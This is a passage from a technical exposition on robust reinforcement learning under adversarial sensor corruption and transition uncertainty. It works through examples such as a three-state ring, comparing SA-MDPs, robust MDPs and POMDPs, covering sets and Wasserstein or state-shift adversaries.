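Zhang and colleagues give the values of the nominal optimum, the fair coin and the two constant policies. The row for $p=0.9$ comes from solving the equations.

| Policy under the strongest sensor adversary | From $S_1$ | From $S_2$ | From $S_3$ |
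|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal optimum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

### No deterministic policy, and then no best policy

In an ordinary MDP, for every randomized policy there is a deterministic one that is at least as good from every state. This fails for SA-MDPs (Theorem 3 of Zhang and colleagues), and the ring is a counterexample. Six of its eight deterministic policies play $A_1$ at some reading and $A_2$ at another. In $S_1$ the adversary shows a reading at which the policy plays $A_1$, and in $S_2$ and $S_3$ it shows one at which the policy plays $A_2$, so the policy earns nothing. The other two are "always stay", which is worse than the coin from $S_1$, and "always move", which is worse than the coin from every state. So no deterministic policy matches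 the coin from all three states. The coin isn't best from every state either, since always staying earns twice as much from $S_2$ and $S_3$.

Theorem 4 also shows that an SA-MDP may have no optimal memoryless policy, even among randomized ones, if "optimal" means at least as good as every other policy from every state. Suppose the ring had one. From $S_2$ it would have to match the 100 that "always stay" earns, which takes a reward of 1 at every step. The adversary can show any of the three readings in $S_2$, so the policy must play $A_1$ with certainty at all of them. The only such policy is "always stay", which earns 0 from $S_1$, where the coin earns 50.

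The best memoryless policy depends on where the run starts. An agent in $S_1$ needs to move and an agent in $S_2$ needs to stay, but with this sensor a memoryless agent can't tell which state it is in. If the run always starts in $S_1$, the best memoryless policy stays with probability of about 0.9 and guarantees about 60.7. If the run starts in each state with equal chance, adding the three equations gives an average value of $100(1+p)/3$, where $p$ is the probability of staying, so the best choice is $p=1$. Always staying then averages 66.7, although it earns nothing in a third of the runs. A designer who wants the robust policy therefore has to specify where the robot starts.

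### From no best policy to no fixed set

Robust MDPs do not have this conflict, as long as nature chooses separately in each state. Grand-Clément proves that in a robust MDP with a compact s-rectangular set, a single memoryless policy is the best memoryless policy from every starting state. (A compact set is closed and bounded, so it contains nature's worst choice.) This holds because, given the values of the next states, the agent and nature play a separate game in each state. The agent can solve these games one at a time and combine the solutions into one policy.

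This result and Theorem 4 imply that no fixed transition set can reproduce a corrupted sensor. The argument below is derived from these two published results and is not a theorem quoted from either work.

1. Suppose that a compact s-rectangular set $\mathcal P$, on the same states and actions as the ring and chosen before the policy, gives every memoryless policy the same worst-case value from every state as the sensor adversary does.
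2. By Grand-Clément's result, some memoryless policy $\pi^*$ has the highest worst-case value over $\mathcal P$ from every state.
3. Since the values agree, $\pi^*$ also has the highest value against the sensor adversary from every state.
4. By Theorem 4, the ring has no such policy, so $\mathcal P$ does not exist.

The argument still works if nature picks each transition row together with its reward, as the fixed-policy reduction requires, because nature still chooses separately in each state.

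Dropping rectangularity doesn't help in the ring, because no set of kernels of any shape gives both "always stay" and the nominal optimum their correct values. Against the sensor adversary, these values from $S_2$ are 100 and 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, "always stay" can reach 100 only by earning 1 at every step under every kernel in the set, including the first step, when it plays $A_1$ in $S_2$. The nominal optimum also plays $A_1$ in $S_2$. In a robust MDP the agent sees its true state, so the nominal optimum earns the same first reward of 1 under every kernel, and its value from $S_2$ is at least 1 rather than 0.

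The harm a corrupted sensor does in $S_2$ depends on what the policy would do at the reading $S_1$, but a robust MDP evaluates a visit to $S_2$ only by what the policy does in $S_2$. If the transition set can depend on the policy, the designer can correct for this by building the policy's behaviour at other readings into the rows. A fixed set cannot include that behaviour because it stays the same when the policy changes.

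The result also limits the use of action adversaries. Every PR adversary has a fixed s-rectangular transition set that reproduces its values for all policies. If a PR adversary matched the corrupted sensor's values for all policies, its transition set would too, which is impossible on the ring for any $\alpha$, even one that varies between states. An action adversary can match the sensor for one policy, or cover it for many, but can't replace the sensor exactly throughout training.

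A designer who ignores this can badly overestimate a policy's value. Suppose the robot on the ring currently runs "always stay". Its induced kernel set contains only the nominal kernel, because no false reading changes its behaviour. If the designer concludes that the sensor is harmless and gives the nominal kernel to a solver, the solver returns the nominal optimum with a computed value of 100. That policy's true worst-case value is 0.

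### When false readings never change the best action

The conflict between starting states disappears if the sensor only confuses states where an optimal policy takes the same action. Let $\pi^*$ be a deterministic optimal policy of the nominal MDP, and assume that for every state $s$ it takes the same action at every reading in $B(s)$ as at $s$. The adversary then cannot change the actions $\pi^*$ takes, so $\pi^*$ keeps its nominal value from every state. If the adversary can also show the true state, no other policy has a higher worst-case value, because a policy's worst-case value is at most its nominal value. The SA-MDP therefore has an optimal memoryless policy, which the designer can find by solving the nominal MDP.

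On the ring, this assumption fails because $S_1$ requires a different action from the other two states. If the sensor could confuse only $S_2$ and $S_3$, the assumption would hold and the nominal optimum would keep its value of 100.

Even so, no fixed transition set would work for all policies. One counterexample under this milder sensor is a policy that leaves $S_1$, stays in $S_2$ and moves on from $S_3$. The adversary shows $S_3$ in both $S_2$ and $S_3$, so the agent keeps moving round the ring, and its value from $S_2$ drops from 100 to 33. The nominal optimum keeps its value of 100 from $S_2$. With the ring's rewards, a transition set can reproduce this only if $A_1$ in $S_2$ stays there and earns 1 under every kernel in the set. The other policy also plays $A_1$ in $S_2$, so the set would give it 100 as well. The assumption makes the best policy's value right but not the values of the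 remaining policies, which a learning algorithm compares on its way to the best one.

The assumption is also much stronger than it looks. In the corridor with the dock in the middle, suppose the sensor can be off by one cell. The robot has to drive east from the second cell and west from the fourth. These cells are two apart, so the sensor never shows one as the other, but it can show the third cell, the dock, when the robot is in either one. Any action the policy takes at that reading is wrong for at least one of the two cells.

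If $B(s)$ contains $\hat s$ and $B(\hat s)$ contains a third state, the policy must play the same action at all three, and likewise at every further state in the chain. On a continuous range of positions with a sensor error of fixed size, such chains connect every position to every other. The assumption then holds only if a single action is optimal everywhere. Any controller that switches between actions violates it near the point where it switches.

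The loss there depends on how much worse the wrong action is. Suppose that in every state, each action an admissible reading can trigger is worth at most $\delta$ less than the best one, assuming optimal play afterwards. Each step then loses at most $\delta$, and the total loss of $\pi^*$ is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Near a switching point $\delta$ is often small, because the two actions are about equally good, but the test has to use $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, not $\delta$. On the original ring, moving on from $S_2$ is worth $0.99\cdot100=99$ and staying is worth 100, so $\delta=1$. The wrong action loses only 1% of the value, but the bound on the total loss is $1/0.01=100$, and the nominal optimum does lose all 100.

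### Putting the reading into the state

A fixed transition set does exist on a larger state space, where each state contains both the true state and the reading, and the agent sees only the reading. Such a model is a robust POMDP, a robust MDP in which the agent doesn't see the full state. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) give a general definition in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, in which the agent and nature share some public observations and may each have private ones. In the sensor problem, the reading is public and nature also sees the true state. Bovy and colleagues assume that each state determines its observation, but they show how to rewrite uncertain observations in this form.

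For an SA-MDP the construction works as follows:

- The states are pairs $(s,o)$, where $s$ is the true state and $o\in B(s)$ is the reading shown there.
- The agent observes $o$. Its policy may use all past readings and its own past actions.
- After action $a$ in $(s,o)$, the true state moves to $s'$ with the nominal probability, and nature chooses the distribution of the next reading within $B(s')$.
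- The reward is the nominal $r(s,a,s')$, which doesn't depend on the readings.
- A start state, in which the agent has nothing to decide, lets nature choose the first reading.

The kernels available to nature are

$$T\big((s',o')\mid(s,o),a\big)=P(s'\mid s,a)\;\nu(o'\mid s,o,a,s'),\qquad \nu(\cdot\mid s,o,a,s')\text{ a distribution on }B(s')$$

The formula depends on the nominal kernel and the sets $B$ but not on the agent's policy, so the designer can specify the transition set before training. Nature's choice after one pair and action doesn't restrict its choice after another, so the set is (s,a)-rectangular over pairs. Every memoryless policy has the same worst-case value here as in the SA-MDP. Nature can now base the reading on more than the true state, but this doesn't help it against a fixed memoryless policy.

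The ring becomes a model with nine pairs and three possible observations. After each of the 18 combinations of pair and action, nature picks one of three readings or randomizes over them. This doesn't contradict the impossibility argument, because Grand-Clément's result requires a policy that can depend on the whole state. An agent that saw both parts of the pair would ignore the reading and earn 100, but the robot sees only the reading.

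In a larger MDP, the list of nature's options can become very long. If an action can lead to ten different states and each has five admissible readings, nature has $5^{10}$, almost ten million, ways to assign readings to them. The designer can avoid this by splitting the step in two. First the true state moves, while the agent sees nothing new and has only a dummy action. Then nature picks one of the five readings for the new state. Discounting each half-step by $\sqrt\gamma$ keeps the discount over the full step at $\gamma$.

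An agent with memory can do much better on the ring than the memoryless policies in the table. If it knows that it starts in $S_1$, it can move once and then stay forever, which has a value of 100 however corrupted the sensor is. If it starts in each state with equal probability and sees only false readings, its best policy is to stay, with a value of 66.7. If it also sees its rewards, it can stay once and, if it receives no reward, infer that it is in $S_1$, move once and then stay. This policy has a value of $\tfrac23\cdot100+\tfrac13\cdot99\approx99.7$. The memoryless model excludes it, so a designer should check whether the agent can see its reward, or something that depends on it, before accepting a low guarantee.

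In an ordinary POMDP, where the agent knows the observation probabilities, it can summarize its past in a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible true state, and then solve an MDP over beliefs. The agent can't do this when an adversary chooses the observations, because what it can infer about the true state from an observation depends on the adversary's strategy, which it doesn't know.

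### A fault that stays the same and a fault that changes

For a memoryless policy, it makes no difference whether the adversary commits to a fixed table of readings or chooses again at every step. Bovy and colleagues draw the same distinction for robust models in general, where static nature picks its probabilities once and dynamic nature may pick new ones each time. Earlier work had shown that both give the same value in (s,a)-rectangular robust MDPs with a finite horizon or discounted rewards. Theorem 1 of Bovy and colleagues states that the optimal values can differ in robust POMDPs.

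An example with one unreliable sensor shows how large the difference can be. A robot knows it is in the west cell of the corridor and reads its sensor once. A trolley then carries it to the west or the east floor cell with equal chance. The robot reads the sensor again and has one attempt at driving to the dock, on a floor that isn't slippery. The sensor either works or reports each cell as the other.

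If the fault is static, the first reading reveals it, so the robot can correct the second reading and always succeed. If nature can choose again, it can swap the second reading with probability one half, which makes that reading uninformative. The best guarantee is then a success probability of one half, which the robot can achieve by tossing a coin. The policy that always succeeds against the static fault can now always fail, because nature can show the correct cell first and swap the next reading, sending the robot the wrong way. Its certified value therefore falls from 1 to 0, although the sensor can produce the same errors at each step in both cases.

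A fully observed robust MDP has no counterpart to the calibration step because the agent already sees its true state. With hidden states, the agent can remember evidence about nature's earlier choices, but this evidence is useful only if nature has to keep those choices.

Bovy and colleagues use a delivery drone to show which kind of nature fits which problem. A dented blade causes a drift whose probability is unknown but fixed, so static nature fits. Wind changes over time, so it needs dynamic nature. An intermediate case is a city that may install monitors in its no-fly zones at some later date, after which their positions stay fixed. Bovy and colleagues use the term "stickiness" for the rule that determines when a choice becomes fixed.

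A wrong calibration constant in a sensor is a static fault, while an attacker who manipulates each camera image is dynamic. A designer who doesn't know which to expect can use the dynamic model. Dynamic nature can always repeat its first choice, so a guarantee against it also covers the static fault, but the agent gives up anything it could gain by calibrating the sensor.

### Who moves first

The value can also depend on whether nature sees the agent's latest action before making its own choice. Bovy and colleagues make this order of play part of the model's definition. The order also matters for the NR adversary, which does more damage to a randomized policy if it sees the drawn action. With a corrupted sensor, the order determines whether the adversary can hide exactly the information the agent is about to need.

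Suppose a robot must fetch a parcel from one of two aisles. In each aisle, a parcel lies on the left or the right shelf with equal chance. The robot commits to an aisle, looks at a camera picture of both, and then reaches to one side. The adversary can black out the picture of one aisle. If the adversary sees which aisle the robot has chosen, it blacks out that one, and the robot finds the parcel half the time. If the adversary must decide before the robot chooses, the robot can choose its aisle by tossing a coin. Half the time it sees its aisle and succeeds, and otherwise it guesses, so it succeeds with probability $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34$. If the adversary also tosses a coin, the robot cannot do better than this.

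The order matters because nature's single choice applies whichever aisle the robot takes. If nature chooses the dynamics separately for each state and action, it can fix a response to each action in advance, so moving first is no disadvantage. The set of pairs constructed above allows this, since $\nu$ may depend on $a$. A designer who knows that the real sensor fault can't react to the robot's commands may therefore get a better guarantee from a smaller set in which the same choice applies to all actions, but has to give up rectangularity.

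### The same problem as a game with hidden information

Bovy and colleagues prove that every robust POMDP corresponds to a partially observable stochastic game, in which two players take turns, the state changes randomly, and each player may see only part of it. Policies in the POMDP correspond to policies in the game with the same value. Changing the stickiness or the order of play turns the same robust POMDP into a different game, which explains the different values in the examples above. Bovy and colleagues also show that with a finite horizon the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. A finite-horizon robust POMDP therefore has a well-defined optimal value from its starting point, if the agent may use memory and randomize.

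Two papers added the reverse direction. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) treats logical goals such as reaching a target or never entering a bad state. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) treats rewards. Both assume dynamic nature and an (s,a)-rectangular set in which nature's options after each state and action are the mixtures of finitely many distributions. The sensor model above satisfies this if the MDP is finite.

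The reward paper turns a robust POMDP into a game by splitting each step in two. The agent's player picks an action $a$ in state $s$, which moves the game to a node $(s,a)$. There nature's player picks one of finitely many distributions, and chance draws the next state from it. Nature's player can produce any mixture of these distributions by randomizing. Both players observe the same thing at $(s,a)$ as at $s$. For the ring, the game has nine nodes for the agent and 18 for nature, and nature chooses among three readings at each of its nodes.

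Each step of the old model takes two steps in the game, so the game's discount factor has to be $\sqrt\gamma$. The reward also arrives one game step later, which multiplies all returns by $\sqrt\gamma$. The theorem about computation requires $\sqrt\gamma$ to be rational, which holds for $\gamma=0.9801=0.99^2$ but not for $\gamma=0.99$.

The reverse translation is harder because nature's player takes separate turns in the game, while nature in a robust POMDP acts within the agent's step. Latha and colleagues therefore give the agent a dummy action on each of nature's turns. A reward in the game may also depend on the move nature's player made, which a robust POMDP can't express directly, so they add a label recording that move to the next state and hide it from both players.

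The two translations match the agent's strategies one to one, and for each strategy the opponent can produce the same distributions of total reward, apart from the constant factor. The equivalence is therefore exact for all policies, and it holds for the average return as well as for criteria such as the average return in the worst 5% of runs. If the fault is dynamic, a designer can train against a corrupted sensor with a solver for partially observable games, and the solution carries over exactly to the robot.

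### What the hidden state costs

The equivalence also transfers results on how hard these problems are. The table compares a robust MDP, in which both sides see the state, with a robust POMDP, in which only the agent's view is limited, as with a faulty sensor. The row on discounted reward and the two on safety come from Latha and colleagues.

| Question about the best policy | Agent sees the true state | Agent sees only observations |
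|---|---|---|
| Can it avoid a bad state for certain? | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can it avoid a bad state with probability at least $p$? | In NP and coNP | Undecidable |
| Can it earn an expected discounted reward above $c$? | In NP and coNP | Undecidable, but one can approximate the value |

A problem in both NP and coNP has short proofs for "yes" and "no" answers that a computer can check quickly. Latha and colleagues show that the reward question for robust MDPs is at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games, which nobody knows how to do in polynomial time. An EXPTIME-complete problem needs exponential time in the worst case, and no algorithm answers every instance of an undecidable problem correctly.

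The reward question is undecidable when it requires an exact comparison with a threshold. One can still approximate the value by cutting the run off once the remaining rewards are too small to matter. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, everything after 66 steps adds less than 0.01. But a robot with three possible readings can see about $3\cdot10^{31}$ different sequences in 66 steps, and a policy with memory may treat each one differently. For problems with a finite horizon, the reward question is decidable but PSPACE-hard, so a fast algorithm for all cases is very unlikely.

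These hardness results cover robust POMDPs in general, but problems with only sensor errors are also as hard as ordinary POMDPs if the agent may use memory. Take any POMDP in which each state determines its observation, and define an SA-MDP on the same states in which $B(s)$ contains all states with the same observation as $s$. The adversary can show one fixed representative of each group, so the agent learns no more than in the POMDP. The agent can ignore which member of the group it reads, so it can guarantee the POMDP's value against any adversary. The two optimal values are equal, so the lower bounds that Latha and colleagues state for ordinary POMDPs, including the undecidability of the discounted reward question, also apply to sensor adversaries. The ring is the extreme case, in which all states form a single group and the agent is effectively blind.

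The attacker has a much easier task, because against a frozen policy it faces an ordinary MDP, which can be solved in polynomial time. A designer can therefore search for a policy with any promising method, even one not proven to find the best policy, and then compute the exact worst-case value of the result.

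## Covering sensor error with a larger transition set, and dynamics error with state shifts

No fixed transition set reproduces a corrupted sensor for every policy, but a designer who wants to train with a robust MDP solver can use a larger set that covers the sensor's effects. A PR adversary with $\alpha=1$ covers any sensor error for every policy, but it is useless on the ring, where it leaves every policy with no reward. Describing the process by the agent's sensor readings instead of its true states gives a better cover.

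### A process described by its readings

The states of the new robust MDP are the readings. Let $B^{-1}(\hat s)=\{s:\hat s\in B(s)\}$ be the set of true states that could have produced the reading $\hat s$. When the agent reads $\hat s$, one step runs as follows:

1. Nature picks a true state $s$ from $B^{-1}(\hat s)$, and the agent draws an action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)$.
2. The nominal kernel moves $s$ to $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, and the agent earns $r(s,a,s')$.
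3. Nature picks the next reading $\hat s'$ from $B(s')$.

The agent observes the full state of this model because the state is the sensor reading. The set depends only on $P$, $r$ and $B$, so the designer can fix it before training and keep it after every retraining. As in the earlier translations, nature chooses each transition together with its reward.

If nature picks $s$ without seeing the drawn action, the set is s-rectangular. The worst-case value $W$ of a memoryless policy then satisfies

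$$W(\hat s)=\min_{s\in B^{-1}(\hat s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\min_{\hat s'\in B(s')}W(\hat s')\Big]$$

If nature chooses after seeing the action, the minimum over $s$ moves inside the sum over $a$. This gives the (s,a)-rectangular version, whose values are the same or lower.

To prove that this is a cover, let $U(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}W(\hat s)$ be the value that the model assigns to a run starting in the true state $s$. Take any reading $\hat s\in B(s)$. Since $s$ is one of the candidates in $B^{-1}(\hat s)$, the minimum in the equation is at most the expression for this particular $s$:

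$$W(\hat s)\le\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma U(s')\big]$$

Taking the minimum over $\hat s\in B(s)$ on both sides gives $U\le\mathcal L U$, where $\mathcal L$ is the operator that Zhang and colleagues use to evaluate a fixed policy against the sensor adversary. Increasing $V$ never decreases $\mathcal LV$, so applying $\mathcal L$ repeatedly gives $U\le\mathcal LU\le\mathcal L^2U\le\dots$. This sequence converges to the true worst-case value, so $U(s)$ never exceeds that value.

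The proof covers policies that react only to the current reading. It also covers policies that use past readings and actions, if nature may base its choices on the same history. Nature can then draw the true state from its conditional distribution given that history under the real adversary, so the readings and rewards follow the same distribution as in the SA-MDP.

### Nature changes its mind

In the cover, nature picks a true state at every step and may pick a different one at the next step, as long as both fit the current reading. The cover therefore combines the sensor adversary with an adversary that can move the robot between states that share a reading.

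Seeing the action gives nature much more power on the ring, where the sensor can show any state as any other. Nature picks $S_1$ whenever the agent stays and $S_2$ whenever it moves. Neither action then earns any reward, so the (s,a)-rectangular version gives every policy a value of 0.

In the s-rectangular version, nature must choose the state before it sees the action. It can choose $S_1$ or $S_2$ with equal probability. Staying and moving then each earn a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, so no policy is worth more than 50. A policy that stays or moves with equal probability earns an expected reward of 1/2 per step in every true state, so the optimal value is exactly 50. This policy's true worst-case value is also 50, so the larger transition set gives its exact value.

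For the policy that always stays, the slack is very large. Its true values from the three states are 0, 100 and 100, but the cover gives 0 at every reading because nature picks $S_1$ as the true state at every step. A robot that stays in $S_2$ can't be in $S_1$ at the next step, but the model has no record of where it was. On the real ring, a policy with memory can reach a value of 100 from a known start in $S_1$, but no policy in the model is worth more than 50 because nature can pick the state by coin toss.

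The s-rectangular version is usually the better choice, since a real sensor adversary commits to a reading before the agent acts. It requires more computation, because finding the best action probabilities at each reading means solving a small game in which the agent picks an action and nature picks a candidate true state. Grand-Clément's result on s-rectangular sets implies that one memoryless policy is best at every reading, so the designer doesn't have to specify a starting state, as they would in the SA-MDP.

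Once training ends, the designer can tighten the cover's certificate by running the exact evaluation for the fixed policy, starting from $U$ instead of zero. Every sweep gives a safe bound. For the policy that always stays, the bound from $S_2$ rises from 0 to 1 after one sweep, reaches about 63 after a hundred, and approaches 100. The cover's slack then affects only which policy training selects.

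### Measurement noise becomes process noise

For a linear system, the cover takes a simple form. Let the true state follow $x'=Ax+Bu$, and let the agent read $y=x+n$, where the error $n$ stays within $\epsilon$. Substituting $x=y-n$ gives the evolution of the reading:

$$y'=x'+n'=A(y-n)+Bu+n'=Ay+Bu+(n'-An)$$

The sensor reading follows the nominal dynamics with an added disturbance $n'-An$. The command $u$ can come from any policy, because the derivation doesn't depend on how the agent chose it. In one dimension, the disturbance is at most $(1+|A|)\epsilon$.

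Take $A=1.1$, $B=1$, $\epsilon=0.05$ and the policy $u=-0.6\,y$. With the policy fixed, the true state follows

$$x'=1.1x-0.6(x+n)=0.5x-0.6n$$

so once the effect of the start has died out, $|x|$ is at most $0.6\cdot0.05/(1-0.5)=0.06$. A sensor with a constant error of $-0.05$ reaches this bound. The cover instead gives $y'=0.5y+w$ with $|w|\le0.05+1.1\cdot0.05=0.105$. The reading then stays within $0.105/0.5=0.21$, and the true state within $0.21+0.05=0.26$.

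The difference comes from treating the disturbance as independent from step to step. The error $n'$ in a new reading enters the current step as $n'$ and the next as $-An'$, so the two effects partly cancel. To reach 0.26, the same error would have to be $+0.05$ when the sensor produces the reading and $-0.05$ when the robot moves on from it. The true position would have to jump by 0.1 at every step. With the factor of 0.5, these jumps add up to 0.2, which is the whole gap between the two bounds.

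The table compares the two bounds on $|x|$ for several systems and policies $u=-Ky$, all with $\epsilon=0.05$.

| System | Gain $K$ | Bound for the fixed policy | Bound from the cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A=1.1$ | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| $A=1.1$ | 1.1 | 0.055 | 0.155 |
| $A=0.5$ | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| $A=0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| $A=1.01$ | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.06 |

With $A=0.5$ the state returns to zero by itself, and sensor errors don't affect a policy that ignores the sensor. Under the cover, however, this policy ranks behind one with a gain of 0.5, because jumps in the reading count as real movement that the controller should counteract. Training on the cover may therefore produce a policy that reacts to sensor noise.

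The last row shows the system from the first row with time steps a tenth as long. The real behaviour barely changes, but nature can now choose a new error ten times per original step instead of once, and the cover's bound grows from 0.26 to 2.06. A designer can reduce this effect by using longer steps in the model, or by limiting how much the error may change between steps. The second option requires including the current error in the state.

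The derivation is most useful to someone who already has a guarantee against errors in the dynamics. Suppose the cart's position sensor may be off by up to 0.01 metres and its velocity sensor is exact. The position reading then moves as if the wheels could slip by up to 0.02 metres per step, and no motor command could imitate a slip of 0.02 metres. A certificate that allows such slips also applies to the readings. If it guarantees that the cart stays within 1 metre of its start, including starts that are off by 0.01 metres, the true position stays within 1.01 metres.

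In the dynamics of the true state, the same sensor error enters only through the command, as $-BKn$, so it is a matched disturbance whose size depends on the policy's gain. In the dynamics of the readings, it is generally unmatched, and its size doesn't depend on the policy. An engineer with an action guarantee needs the true-state translation, while one with a transition guarantee can use either.

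### Moving the state instead of the kernel

Conversely, an error in the dynamics can be replaced by something simpler to search. Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* that any error in the dynamics affects the run only by changing the next state. They let the nominal kernel produce a next state, then let an adversary move the robot to the worst state nearby.

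They measure errors in the dynamics by the Wasserstein distance. Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, explain it as the least work needed to turn one pile of sand into another, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels. Formally, for a distance $d$ between states and an order $p\ge1$,

$$\mathbb W_p(\mu,\nu)=\Big(\min_{X\sim\mu,\;Y\sim\nu}\mathbb E\big[d(X,Y)^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

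where the minimum runs over all ways of drawing $X$ and $Y$ jointly. The Wasserstein uncertainty set of radius $\epsilon$ contains, for each state and action, every next-state distribution within this distance of the nominal one.

Total variation ignores how far probability moves. If a cart always ends up 0.02 further along than the model predicts, the total variation distance is 1 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.02. A Wasserstein set of radius 0.02 therefore contains this error, while PR and contamination sets exclude it unless $\alpha$ or $R$ is 1.

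The state-conservative value of a policy satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\tilde s\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[\min_{s'\in B_\epsilon(\tilde s)}\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')\Big]$$

where $B_\epsilon(\tilde s)$ is the set of states within $\epsilon$ of $\tilde s$. The search runs over nearby states instead of over probability distributions. The operator on the right is a contraction, so repeated sweeps converge as they do for a corrupted sensor.

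If the nominal transitions and all those nature may choose are deterministic, this equals the worst case over the Wasserstein set. Each distribution then puts all its weight on one state, so the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the ordinary distance between their states, and the set is the ball $B_\epsilon$. The full objective of Kuang and colleagues differs slightly because it also shifts the starting state, which a transition set leaves unchanged.

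The equality fails if nature may choose random transitions. Kuang and colleagues point out that a distribution close to a single state in Wasserstein distance can still give distant states a small probability. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and a robot drives for 100 steps past a pit one metre from its path. A state shift cannot move the robot into the pit in one step. But the order-1 Wasserstein set includes a kernel that puts it there with probability 0.01 at each step, so over 100 steps the robot falls with probability $1-0.99^{100}\approx63\%$. In the order-2 set, the largest such probability is 0.0001, which gives about a 1% chance of falling over the run.

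Random nominal transitions add another difference, because the Wasserstein radius limits the average distance, so nature can move some outcomes farther than others. Suppose a step is equally likely to end 0.03 from an edge or far from any edge. With an order-1 Wasserstein radius of 0.02, nature can push the first outcome over the edge and leave the second alone, for an average shift of 0.015. A state-conservative adversary with $\epsilon=0.02$ can't reach the edge, because it can move each outcome by at most 0.02.

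The two models also agree for random transitions if the order is infinite, because $\epsilon$ then limits how far any probability can move. For the same radius, the finite-order set contains the infinite-order set. A guarantee over the finite-order set therefore covers state shifts, but a state-conservative guarantee doesn't cover the whole finite-order set.

For the cart, state shifts also cover errors that no action adversary could produce. A cart 25% heavier than planned has a velocity error of at most 0.02 per step, and one 20% lighter has an error of at most 0.025. Allowing shifts of up to 0.025 in each coordinate covers both carts and the 0.02 wheel slip, for any policy.

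To train with neural networks, Kuang and colleagues replace the search over the ball with a linear approximation. If $U(s)$ is the value of the state and each coordinate can shift by up to $\epsilon$, the worst shift lowers $U$ by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes of $U$. With slopes of 3 for position and 4 for velocity, the drop is about $7\epsilon$. The method subtracts this amount during training and needs no modified simulator. The approximation holds only for small $\epsilon$, so the result is not a guaranteed bound on the drop.

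### Versions based on optimal transport

Later work handles random transitions by giving nature a budget for moving probability. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, allow any cost function for moving a next state elsewhere and limit the average cost. If the cost is a distance raised to a power, the minimum average cost is the Wasserstein distance raised to the same power. If every move costs 1, however short, the minimum is the total variation distance. Their experiments use a cost based on the percentage difference between the perturbed and nominal changes in state.

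Their Theorem 1 turns the search over distributions into a search for a function that moves each sampled next state. The training algorithm applies this function after the agent has collected its data, so the real robot never experiences the disturbance. But a function sends each state to a single destination, so if the nominal next state is certain, it can't reproduce the kernel that leaves the robot on its path 99% of the time and drops it into the pit otherwise. Reproducing that kernel requires a random shift, so an engineer with a deterministic simulator should check whether a certificate of this type includes such kernels.

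*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 method that limits the expected Wasserstein distance from a reference model. If the expectation is over states and actions, an adversary can concentrate its changes in the states where they do the most damage, and a certificate with the same radius at every state doesn't cover this case. The survey also attributes a more tractable computation to Yang (2017), in which each worst-case update becomes a finite convex program if the nominal distribution has finitely many outcomes.

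The name "Wasserstein distributionally robust MDP" can also mean a different model. Derman and Mannor draw their ball around a probability distribution over entire kernels, so its radius doesn't measure how far the next state may move. Grand-Clément proves that a model of this kind that draws a new kernel at every period is equivalent to an ordinary robust MDP with an s-rectangular set. An engineer should convert a certificate from such a model into a set of kernels before comparing it with a sensor or motor error.

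### A shifted state is not a shifted reading

The state-conservative adversary and the sensor adversary may both use the same ball around the state, and their equations look alike. At a state $s$, they minimize

$$\text{reading shift: }\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,Q(s,a)\qquad\qquad\text{state shift: }\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid s')\,Q(s',a)$$

over $\hat s$ and $s'$ respectively. After a reading shift, the agent acts for $\hat s$ while the robot is still in $s$. After a state shift, the robot really is in $s'$, and the agent knows it. Kuang and colleagues note that this leaves a gap between algorithms designed for the two problems.

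On the ring, the nominal optimal policy earns nothing against the sensor adversary. If the sensor works but nature can move the robot to any state, the same policy takes the right action everywhere and earns 100. A robot that drives straight across a bridge whatever its sensor shows is unaffected by sensor error but vulnerable to state shifts. If the bridge is one metre wide, ten sideways shifts of 0.05 metres take the robot from the middle to the edge.

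The two shifts are easy to mix up even within one method. The exact algorithm from Kuang and colleagues chooses the new action probabilities at $s$ that maximize the worst result over all nearby states $s'$, with the same probabilities for each $s'$. This is the right rule for an agent that doesn't know which of these states it is in. But the algorithm's evaluation step assumes that the agent sees the shifted state.

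The update lowers the value on the ring, although their Proposition 3 states that it never does. Under state shifts that can reach every state, the nominal optimum is worth 100, and in each state the right action is worth 100 and the wrong one 99. The best single distribution for all three states is the fair coin, whose worst result is 99.5, so the update replaces a policy worth 100 with one worth 50. The objective they use for neural networks avoids this problem by letting the action depend on the shifted state.

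The observed-state cover for a sensor error of $\epsilon$ also protects against state shifts of $\epsilon$. Nature can imitate a shift from $\tilde s$ to $s'$ by showing the reading $s'$ after the kernel has produced $\tilde s$, then choosing $s'$ as the true state. The cover also protects against both errors at once if their sizes add up to at most $\epsilon$, which is part of why it is pessimistic.

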